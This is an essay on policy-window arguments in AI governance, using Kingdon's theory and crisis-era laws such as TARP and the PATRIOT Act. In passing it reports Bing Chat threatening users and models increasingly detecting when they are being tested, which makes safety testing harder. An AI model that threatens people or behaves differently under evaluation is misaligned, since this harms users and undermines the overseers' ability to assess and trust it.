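# Acting before the analysis is complete: policy-window arguments in AI governance

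## What a policy window is

A policy window is a limited period in which a government is unusually likely to take up a particular proposal. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the idea its standard form in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues get the attention of officials in Washington. Scholars have since used it to explain why laws sometimes pass quickly after years of inaction. In AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, the term has become part of an argument that advocates should act before they have worked out which policy is best, because chances to pass rules are rare and go to whoever is ready. Others in the field answer that acting early has produced weak bills and damaging alliances, and has entrenched ideas that made later work harder.

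Both camps borrow Kingdon's image of a policy window, but his theory is more specific than the image and supports patient preparation at least as much as speed.

### The garbage can and the three streams

Kingdon treated identifying a problem, drawing up solutions and choosing one as separate activities that can happen in any order, as Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016). He was arguing against the idea that government follows a tidy sequence, in which a policymaker identifies a problem, the bureaucracy draws up possible solutions and the policymaker picks the best one.

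He found the idea in the theory of organisations. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published a "garbage can" model of how universities and similar bodies, which they called "organized anarchies", reach decisions. The defining conditions listed in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) include short time, unsettled preferences and participants who drift in and out. In the model, a meeting is like a bin into which people throw whatever they bring. Some bring complaints, and others bring a scheme they have favoured for years and want to attach to a complaint. The decision depends a good deal on which complaints and schemes are present that day.

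Kingdon applied this to the US federal government, where he studied health and transport policy. He asked how a subject gets onto the agenda, the short list of matters getting serious attention from officials at a given time. He divided the activity around government into three largely independent streams.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to deal with. Officials attend to only a few of the many they could. A condition may get their attention because a statistic worsens, because people complain about an existing programme, or because of what Kingdon's followers call a focusing event, such as a crash, a scandal or an epidemic. How people define the condition matters as much as how bad it is. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which people have understood over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product that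 harms those who choose it, and as the cause of a public health epidemic. Each definition, or frame, suggests a different policy.

The policy stream consists of proposals circulating among specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts. These specialists criticise and combine the proposals, and drop most of them. The politics stream consists of election results, changes of administration, pressure from organised interests and what politicians take to be the national mood.

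A subject has a real chance of being acted on when someone joins a recognised problem to an available proposal while politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called this coupling, and he called the people who do it policy entrepreneurs, meaning individuals or groups who invest time and reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. In one of Kingdon's examples, advocates of urban mass transit offered Washington much the same proposal three times, first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a cure for pollution when the environmental movement rose, and then as a way to save energy after the oil shocks.

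Entrepreneurs can achieve only a limited amount. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", a phrase that Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, use to stress that entrepreneurs do not control the conditions they work in. Later researchers give them a more active part. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé's (2026) review for the Brookings Institution, describes advocates who move an issue between forums until they find a sympathetic one (venue shopping), and others who arrange the decision process so that opponents have little part in it. The review also reports work by Khanal and colleagues (2025) on large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", with enough money and expertise to influence all three streams at once. These companies are therefore waiting for policy windows too, along with people who want AI rules.

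### What opens and closes a window

A window opens because something changes in the problem stream or the politics stream. The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's list of these changes: a new problem or a new definition of an old one, a change of administration or parliament, or a shift in the national mood. According to the same summary, windows close because a crisis passes, a key official leaves, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, no single proposal emerges from the competing ones, or the problem appears to have been fixed.

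The last two reasons have opposite implications for whether advocates should hurry. If they are still arguing over the best policy when officials ask for one, the window may close before they agree. But passing a weak law can also close it, because legislators can then tell voters that they have dealt with the matter.

Some policy windows open on a known schedule, such as those created by US elections, annual budgets and the renewal of programmes with an expiry date. Others open unpredictably, after disasters, court rulings or scandals. An advocate who misses one budget cycle knows when the next begins, although the people in office may have changed by then, whereas one who misses the window after a disaster does not know when officials will next care as much. Arguments for urgency are therefore stronger for unpredictable windows, and advocates who start drafting only after such a window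 opens cannot expect to finish in time.

In his book, Kingdon explained how issues get onto the agenda but said little about how a bill then wins a majority. Nicole Herweg and colleagues (2015) addressed this by distinguishing two windows. In the agenda window, a policy entrepreneur joins a problem to a proposal and gets officials to take it up. In the decision window, politicians with formal power seek the votes through concessions and package deals. Signé notes a later revision by Øvald (2024), who found that the agenda window usually produces a commitment to act before the proposal is finished. A burst of hearings and ministerial speeches can therefore be a real window even if most of the content is still open to bargaining.

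### Preparation and speed

The case for speed has a basis in the theory. Attention moves on, and in Cairney and Zahariadis's account most windows for major change close before anyone uses them. Officials also never finish their analysis. Kingdon built on the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people decide with limited time and information, so on his account lawmakers always act, to some degree, before they fully understand the problem. Requiring complete knowledge before making AI policy would set a standard that no other field meets.

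Kingdon's findings about winning proposals count against improvisation, however. Attention can shift in a week, but a workable plan for major change takes far longer to develop. Successful proposals have usually been through what he called softening up, in which advocates spend years making an idea familiar. They have lunch with officials, circulate papers, testify at hearings and draft bills that they do not expect to pass. Over that time, specialists apply some fairly stable tests: whether the idea would work in practice, whether it fits the values of the people who would have to support it, whether its cost is tolerable, and whether the public and elected politicians would accept it. Ideas are often scaled back in the process. The entrepreneurs in Kingdon's book then "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", and their ability to act quickly when a window opens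 depends on this earlier work. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only once they know that a solution exists, so preparation can help to open the window as well as to use it.

Early US policy on AI fits this pattern. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to 63 strategic documents that the federal government published or curated between 2016 and 2020. The documents constantly referred to the ethics of AI, but their concrete recommendations were mostly traditional innovation policy, such as research funding, access to data and a larger technical workforce. Privacy did better than inequality. Schiff's tentative explanation, based on Kingdon's criteria, is that officials believed engineers could do something about privacy, whereas proposals on inequality looked neither technically feasible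 nor acceptable in American politics. Concern had spread well before there were usable proposals. Schiff suggested that advocates who could turn their concerns into specific policies might still find a willing audience.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a serious alternative to the view that every proposal needs softening up. Their punctuated equilibrium theory describes long periods of stability broken by sudden change, and they argue that radical proposals can succeed quickly when they reach a forum with little commitment to existing policy. Cairney and Jones present this as a different kind of evolution from Kingdon's, with fast and disruptive change in a minority of cases. AI in the early 2020s looks like a candidate for such change, since few legislatures had an established policy to defend. Punctuated equilibrium theory explains how an untested idea can get through, but it gives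 no reason to expect the idea to be a good one.

Kingdon's theory has the same limit. It concerns which proposals governments take up, and a bad proposal can be well timed. Someone who argues from policy windows to early action therefore needs the further premise that an imperfect rule now does more good, or leaves better options for later, than a sounder rule that may never pass.

### How well the evidence supports the theory

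Few theories of policymaking have attracted as many users as Kingdon's. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg (2024), in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, count 645 English-language journal articles from 2000 to 2022 that applied it to evidence. Of these, 334 come from a review of 2014 to 2022 by DeLeo and colleagues. They began with 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon or the main later chapters on his theory, and found that fewer than one in ten applied it to evidence. The counts leave out work in other languages, which can be extensive. Van den Dool and Qiu (2025), in *Policy processes in China*, found 22 articles on China in English and 156 in Chinese.

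The large number of articles that use the theory is poor evidence that it has been tested rigorously. In the review by DeLeo and colleagues, 27 percent of the articles are about health and 25 percent are about governance, and Schiff notes that scholars have rarely applied the framework to technology. The great majority of applications are case studies. Cairney and Jones read 41 applications that a leading expert on the framework had picked out as good examples, and judged that few engaged seriously with wider theory and that some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's concepts. They blame the low barrier to entry, since a researcher can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of chapters.

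Case studies of successful laws are not enough to show whether policy windows matter. A researcher who works backwards from a statute will nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, because no statute passes without them. Researchers also need to study occasions when the same elements were present and nothing passed. Herweg and colleagues have tried to make this possible by stating the core claim as a hypothesis: a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point to promising quantitative tests of individual parts of the theory. However, a panel proposal from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA) still lists hypothesis tests, quantitative work and standard definitions among the field's needs.

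Researchers can measure one part of the theory, the effect of a shock. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared US states after a mass shooting with states that had not had one. Legislators introduced about 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a shooting. The number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions rose markedly in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, but they found no significant effect on enacted laws where Democrats did. A shock can therefore open an agenda window without opening a decision window, or it can open a decision window for those who want the opposite policy.

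Thomas Birkland's research on focusing events, as Signé reports it, also found that a disaster does not open a window automatically. Much depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. This helps correct a cruder theory that circulates among people who work on AI risk. The economist Milton Friedman held that only a crisis produces real change and that governments then take up whatever ideas are available. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a forum post, defends a slightly milder version, in which crises explain most major policy changes. It cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001. Laws written after crises give this view some support, but governments also act without a crisis. Fehsenfeld (2021), writing about forward-looking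 laws in the US Congress, cites Alan Jacobs's study of ten pension reform decisions in four countries. In many of these, governments imposed near-term costs on voters to keep benefits stable in the long term.

Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of whether public attention to AI on social media is followed by attention in Congress. Schiff found that it is for AI in general, but when the subject was separated by frame, legislators responded to public discussion of AI's economic side but not of its ethics. An advocate who sees public worry about AI growing cannot infer that Congress is about to act on it.

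The evidence is weaker on how long windows last and how often they reopen. Kingdon called them short but gave no length in weeks or months, and the framework has no standard figure. Any figure would be hard to interpret while researchers disagree about when a window begins and ends. The term is also applied to very different lengths of time. Schiff wrote of a window "not yet closed" at the end of a study that covered five years of documents, whereas the attention that follows a disaster may be gone in a season. Anyone who says that a window will shut by the spring is making a forecast about one legislature, and has to support it with facts about that legislature rather than by citing Kingdon.

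### Two different windows

So far "window" has meant a political window, a period when lawmakers or officials are attentive and willing to act. This is the only kind in Kingdon's theory. People who write about AI risk also use the word for a prevention window, the time before a dangerous capability exists or spreads, when a rule could still prevent the harm. The political window depends on politicians and events, while the prevention window depends on how fast the technology advances and how widely developers release it.

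The political window and the prevention window can be open at different times. A catastrophe would probably open the political window when it was already too late to prevent that particular harm. In a quiet year, there may be plenty of time to prevent a harm but no legislator interested in it.

An argument can shift from one meaning to the other unnoticed. In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, and warned that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". It based this warning on what AI models would soon be able to do, so the claim was about the prevention window. An advocate might repeat the warning and conclude that legislators must pass the current bill, flaws included, because there will be no second chance. That conclusion is right only if no better bill could pass within the eighteen months. Showing this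 takes evidence about the legislature, such as who chairs the committee, when the session ends and whether the sponsors would try again, rather than a forecast about AI models. The reverse also happens, when an approaching election makes a bill seem technically urgent even though its subject could safely wait a year.

### Why people spoke of a window in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use on the web, on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. Politicians who had treated AI as a specialist subject now heard about it from constituents, and in the spring prominent researchers signed open letters about its dangers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. That September Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began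 a series of closed forums with company heads, researchers and civil-society groups. In November the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. South Korea and Britain co-hosted a second summit the following May.

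## The argument for acting early and the argument for waiting

After ChatGPT drew attention to AI, people who wanted AI rules could either back the proposals they already had or take time to work out which proposals were good. The argument for backing existing proposals rests on four premises, any of which could be false.

1. Windows for AI rules are brief. This is false if attention to AI lasts for years, or comes back so often that missing one occasion costs little. A technology that keeps entering new parts of people's lives may well keep producing occasions.
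2. Windows reward whoever arrives with a proposal. This is false if lawmakers usually promise to act first and settle the content later, because latecomers can then still influence it. It is also false if well-funded opponents decide the outcome however carefully advocates have prepared.
3. The next window may come too late to prevent the worst harms. This is false if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually and cause smaller accidents first, so that lawmakers return to the subject in time.
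4. Someone can repair a flawed rule later. This is false if companies have organised themselves around the rule, if legislators regard the subject as closed, or if the fight over the first version has used up the goodwill that a second would need.

An advocate who accepts all four claims should push the best available proposal now, even though further analysis might show that a different one is better. Someone who accepts only that windows are brief and that prepared advocates are better placed to use them has a reason to prepare, but not yet to back a bill of uncertain merit. To back the bill, they must also believe that later may be too late and that mistakes can be fixed, and each of those beliefs needs its own evidence.

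### Early choices in a young field

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas wrote of a "closing window of opportunity" in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), almost two years before ChatGPT. They meant the state of AI policy as a field, not the attention of any legislature. People had not yet settled how to describe AI's problems, which kinds of rules to use or who would work with whom. Stix and Maas expected all of this to become rigid as the public formed views and organised interests took positions. They also feared that other groups would establish less helpful ways of describing AI first, and pointed to the growing talk of an arms race.

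Researchers were split between those working on present problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those working on the dangers of much more capable future systems. Officials who watched them quarrel might dismiss both as interest groups. To address this split, Stix and Maas recommended an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a deal in which people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. For example, a researcher who fears disinformation at the next election and one who fears that societies will eventually lose the ability to reason together could both back the same rule on AI-generated falsehoods.

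The argument for acting early draws on two historical cases. In 2003, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, two leading figures in nanotechnology, left people with a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to engage politicians in developing it responsibly. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems were more successful. They agreed on concrete goals, stayed in contact with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. The missile case is better evidence for reaching agreement than for acting quickly, since that community of scientists formed in the 1950s and 1960s, years before the treaty.

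Stix and Maas acknowledged that a premature agreement on policy X may end the conversation that would have led both sides to prefer policy Y, and that a sloppy agreement may contain principles too vague to guide anybody. They also acknowledged that they were assuming AI issues are urgent, which others might dispute.

### Three reasons for delay, and one advocate's answers

By 2025 people were also arguing about how to divide money and staff between research and advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. In May 2025 he argued against three reasons for waiting: that nobody is yet sure which policies would help, that AI safety advocates have not learned how to persuade politicians, and that the movement has too few experienced people.

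He thought several of the policies were clearly better than nothing. In his view, a company about to deploy a billion-dollar model should first have to check in with someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator. He estimated that his group's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He considered his estimate of the benefit conservative: if a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 percent chance of averting a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. But the 0.1 percent is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much an audit requirement changes the odds of a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, a badly designed rule that raised the odds by 0.1 percent would do $1 trillion of damage.

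Green-Lowe had a better reply to the worry that rules will go out of date. He argued that this worry justifies waiting only if the rules will be easier to draft later, or if an outdated law does more harm than good. He accepted that it used to be wise to give a confusing technology a few years to settle. But he expected AI to change faster and faster, so later drafters would face an even less stable subject. His group's model bill would also have created an office to keep revising its technical thresholds.

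On skill and staff, he argued that people learn politics by practising it, and that money, recruiters and training could produce useful advocates within months. He was also asking donors to double or triple the budgets of groups like his own, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

The most persuasive part of his case is his estimate of how long regulation takes. A bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support would probably need at least six to nine months to pass. An agency would then have to hire staff, write regulations and give companies time to comply, which brought his estimate to October 2027. That support did not exist, and he thought building it might take three years, so rules would start to change what companies do in about 2030. These delays would arise even if policy windows opened every year.

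The timetable is a stronger reason to start campaigning early than to accept whatever text is being proposed, and Green-Lowe's own practice reflected this. His group mainly prepared legislation, talked to people about it and got ready for a crisis, which is close to what Kingdon called "softening up". He also criticised advocates who had sought an executive order without Republican support.

### Acting in order to find out

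Opponents of early rules often ask for evidence first. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counters that too strict a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to reveal. When users found in early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from companies that regulation would affect. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

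Casper and his co-authors compared the demand for more evidence with earlier campaigns. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The resemblance is real, but the comparison has two weaknesses. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas much of the argument about advanced AI in early 2025 concerned harms that had not yet happened. The comparison also includes only dangers that turned out to be real, and estimating how often a demand for evidence is a mistake requires counting false alarms too.

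Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing information.

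They listed 15 such measures, including a register of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also favours more reporting by frontier developers, because it would help research into the risks.

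This case for early action depends on mistakes doing little harm. Suppose a law requires developers to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the drafters set the threshold badly. Casper and colleagues think some companies would do more paperwork than intended, a burden they call practically negligible compared with the risks. Critics also worry that reporting rules will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

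### The case for waiting

A reporting rule may do its supporters serious political harm even if it costs companies little. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) lists reporting obligations and new paperwork among the burdens that make early AI rules unpopular. Companies feel these burdens at once, but the benefit is preventing a future disaster, so nobody's life visibly improves in the near term. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote this in December 2024. He thought advocates had spent the previous two years asking too much of the policy window that ChatGPT opened.

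He attributed part of the trouble to regulating systems that do not yet exist. To justify strict rules for them, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, and their qualifications were lost in short meetings and press coverage. When a danger did not arrive as quickly as officials had expected, as he thought had happened with AI-assisted biological weapons, the advocates had less credibility when they gave their next warning.

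Alliances also worked against safety advocates. In Europe, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole bill seemed likely to fail, they defended it alongside a broad civil-society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, an endorsement from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA let critics present a safety bill as an attempt to slow AI adoption. The bill's opponents, who included academics in favour of openly released models and companies outside the established leaders, mostly kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew each other and knew which attacks to use.

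Green-Lowe replied to Leicht by name, arguing that a bill draws opposition whenever it is introduced, so waiting only delays the opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them, at least one of whom would notice a bill. He added that years of warnings without a bill would have made the advocates look insincere. He is surely right about the large companies, but Leicht was also worried about academics and smaller firms, and the number of lobbyists does not show whether they would have organised anyway. Neither writer compares similar bills with and without an earlier failed attempt, which would be needed to settle the point.

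Leicht thought advocates should have put more of their effort into government institutes that study AI risks, which meet less resistance than binding rules and build expertise and credibility for the next window. He conceded that his argument assumes a fairly smooth increase in risk, with smaller harms alerting people along the way. He wrote that his view is less persuasive if capabilities jump suddenly. If advocates believed this was their only chance, they should have pushed harder than they did.

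Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, also assumed gradual progress, but was more hopeful about later windows. He thought that many people who wrote about AI catastrophe had wrongly pictured humanity ignoring the danger. In 2023, when AI was still relatively harmless, there had already been a US executive order, a congressional hearing and an international summit. Barnett concluded that governments would regulate AI by default, and more strictly as it grew more capable. He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

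Barnett worried about the quality of the rules. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act with strong support from both parties. It banned people from bypassing digital locks even where they infringed no copyright, and some critics hold that this discouraged research on cryptography and left infrastructure less secure. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on a later book by Maas, likewise finds examples of over-extension in early attempts to regulate online activity. Barnett expected rules to come anyway, so he wanted advocates to work on making them well targeted.

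Readers objected that the measures of 2023 are poor evidence of what governments do by default, because campaigners had worked hard for them. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media support Barnett better, because fear of an AI catastrophe had less influence there. One point against him is that President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025, so even a prompt government response may not last. Barnett's forecast also allows for rules that arrive in 2034, so it doesn't reassure anyone who expects dangerous systems by then.

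### Knowing too little, then acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this trade-off for technology in general. People can still control a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018) because too many businesses and users depend on the technology as it is. In this Collingridge dilemma, people who want early rules can cite the difficulty of gaining control later, while people who want to wait can cite the lack of early knowledge about harms.

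*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct and to keep several options open. Genus and Stirling found that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including much of this advice. Legislators could follow his advice by setting a date for review, by letting a regulator change a threshold, or by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Collingridge warned that flexibility usually has serious drawbacks. In legislation, two of these drawbacks are that companies cannot plan around a rule that may lapse and that each renewal gives opponents another chance to end it.

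*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience, mainly of environmental, health and safety rules. Regulators often started late and then caught up. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they required manufacturers to make them cleaner. Supporters of control often lost at first, but their case grew stronger as the harm increased and the remedies improved. This is the best historical support for the view that later policy windows will open.

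The pattern held most reliably where people already understood how the harm arose. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits familiar gases. Control was harder for newly identified kinds of harm, for risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and for broad, loosely defined capabilities. The last of these closely describes general-purpose AI. Catching up also counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, the same condition Leicht and Barnett needed.

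Delay can weaken the case for acting at all. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic. Closing a border makes most sense early, before the disease has spread, even though information is poor then. By the time the information is much better, a closure may achieve little. If harms from AI spread in the same way, analysts could finish their work too late for its conclusions to be useful.

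After the Bletchley Park summit, governments backed a scientific review of AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI can advance faster than evidence about its risks. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make prevention impossible if capabilities advance suddenly.

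A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described a more serious risk of early action, warning that it can entrench ineffective measures. Such measures waste effort and, once entrenched, can also prevent better ones from being adopted.

The 2025 edition mentions two partial solutions. Companies or governments can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguard, or they can require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Either approach lets lawmakers set up a procedure early and let later evidence determine how strict the restrictions are. Both need tests that work, however, and more time will not necessarily bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that reliable testing had become harder, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested.

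### An illustration with invented numbers

A toy model shows how these disagreements are related. Its numbers are invented and illustrate only how the answer changes with the assumptions.

Let q be the value of a policy that works as intended, and L the cost of a locked-in error, meaning a mistake that persists after people have recognised it. Let p0 be the chance of such an error if advocates act now, and p1 the smaller chance after more analysis. Let s be the chance that the window is still open when they finish the analysis. If it has closed, R is the value of whatever later windows offer. Then:

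Acting now = q − p0·L

Waiting = s·(q − p1·L) + (1 − s)·R

Suppose q = 10, p0 = 0.4, p1 = 0.15 and s = 0.5. If L = 12, acting now is worth 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 5.2, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 − 0.15 × 12) + 0.5R = 4.1 + 0.5R. The table gives the results for L = 12 and for a smaller L.

| Cost of a locked-in error (L) | Value of later windows (R) | Acting now | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
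| 12 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

When errors are hard to reverse, acting now is better than waiting if later windows are worth nothing, but not if they are worth 4. The two options break even at 2.2. When errors are easy to reverse, acting now is better at both values. The policy and the quality of the analysis are the same throughout, so the better choice in this example depends on whether another window will open and how easily errors can be reversed.

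Rearranging the formulas shows why. Acting now is better when

(1 − s)·(q − p1·L − R) > (p0 − p1)·L

The left side is the expected loss from a window that closes during the analysis, and the right side is the expected loss avoided by making fewer errors. Barnett in effect believes that R is large, which shrinks the left side. Leicht believes that L is large, because a bad early campaign leaves behind organised opponents and damaged credibility. Casper and colleagues look for rules with a small L. Green-Lowe doubts that more research would improve the choice much, which puts p1 close to p0. If both are 0.4, the right side is zero, and acting now beats waiting by 5.2 to 4.6 even with L at 12 and R at 4.

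The chance that the window stays open also matters. If L is 12 and there are no later windows, waiting is still the better choice when s is above about 0.63. An advocate who is fairly sure that a committee will take up the same bill next year can reasonably wait until then.

The model leaves out harm during the delay. In the case where waiting is worth 6.1 and acting early 5.2, acting early is better if the policy would have prevented harm worth more than 0.9 during the delay. The model also assumes that no rule passes if advocates leave the window unused, but rivals may use it to pass their own. R can then be negative, since advocates may find it harder to replace a bad law than to pass a first one. At R = −4, waiting is worth only 2.1.

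Another simplification in the formula favours acting now. It assumes that a bill passes if advocates push it, but a failed campaign may bring no policy and still reduce the value of later windows. The formula also favours waiting in one respect, because it gives no credit for what people learn from a rule in force. A reporting law that passes this year could make the next law less likely to contain a serious error, which is the main benefit Casper and colleagues expect from such a law.

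## Laws written after crises in finance and security

Some hurried laws on finance and national security are old enough for their results to be known. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that proposals written before a crisis determine almost entirely what the US Congress passes after it. The post cites the bank rescue of 2008, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Earlier proposals existed in all three cases, but none was a finished statute. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a response to accounting frauds, is also relevant because researchers had already studied some of the ideas that Congress put into it.

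| Law | Crisis | Time from crisis to law | What existed beforehand | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank rescue (TARP), 2008 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | 18 days | A Treasury options memo from April 2008 | The Treasury bought bank shares instead of mortgage assets |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 45 days | Surveillance powers that officials had sought in the 1990s | Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent and later narrowed one |
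| Cyber incident reporting law, 2022 | SolarWinds hack | 15 months | A commission's recommendation from March 2020 | The responsible agency missed its 2025 deadline for detailed rules |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron and WorldCom frauds | About 9 months after Enron, 5 weeks after WorldCom | Proposals that regulators had pressed for years | Small companies got relief from a costly audit rule |

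### The bank rescue of 2008

On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill. It would have let the Treasury buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from financial institutions without court review. A Treasury spokeswoman told *Forbes* that the figure was not based on any particular data point.

In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a ten-page memo on how the government might rescue the banking system, which they called the "Break the Glass" plan. Its main option was to buy $500 billion of mortgage assets, and one alternative was to buy shares in the banks. Officials had this analysis of the options ready, but they wrote the three-page bill only in September. The claim by gabsherm that the Treasury had drafted the three pages months before the crisis confuses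 the bill with the earlier memo.

The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). By then legislators had divided the money into instalments, provided for judicial review, and added an inspector general, an oversight panel and limits on executive pay. The final text also let the Treasury buy any financial instrument if, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, it judged the purchase necessary for financial stability.

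The Treasury needed that wider wording almost at once. On 14 October it announced that it would put up to $250 billion into bank shares, and in November it dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets. The preparation had helped, since the April memo had considered buying shares, but the September bill had been written for the abandoned plan.

The Treasury eventually paid out about $443 billion under TARP, and later official estimates put the net cost near $31 billion. Its authority to make new commitments expired in October 2010 under a time limit in the law. A time limit suited TARP because the government needed the power only for an emergency.

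### The PATRIOT Act and its expiry dates

In this case gabsherm is largely right that the proposals already existed but lacked political will. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the following year. The Justice Department revived several old requests in the draft it sent to Congress about a week after the attacks of September 2001. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more restrained version, but House leaders brought a different text to the floor. Only one senator voted against the final bill.

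Sceptical legislators won a concession the administration had not wanted, under which sixteen surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. The legal scholars Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, quoted in Blackman's *Regulating After Crises* (2011), credited these sunset clauses with forcing a new debate, and contrasted the law with Sarbanes-Oxley, which had none.

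In that debate Congress kept most of what it had passed in haste, making 14 of the 16 temporary provisions permanent in March 2006. Bargaining over these provisions also led Congress to order, in the renewal law, an audit of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval. The PATRIOT Act had permanently made these letters easier to issue, and the FBI's requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 39,000 in 2003. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had widely misused them.

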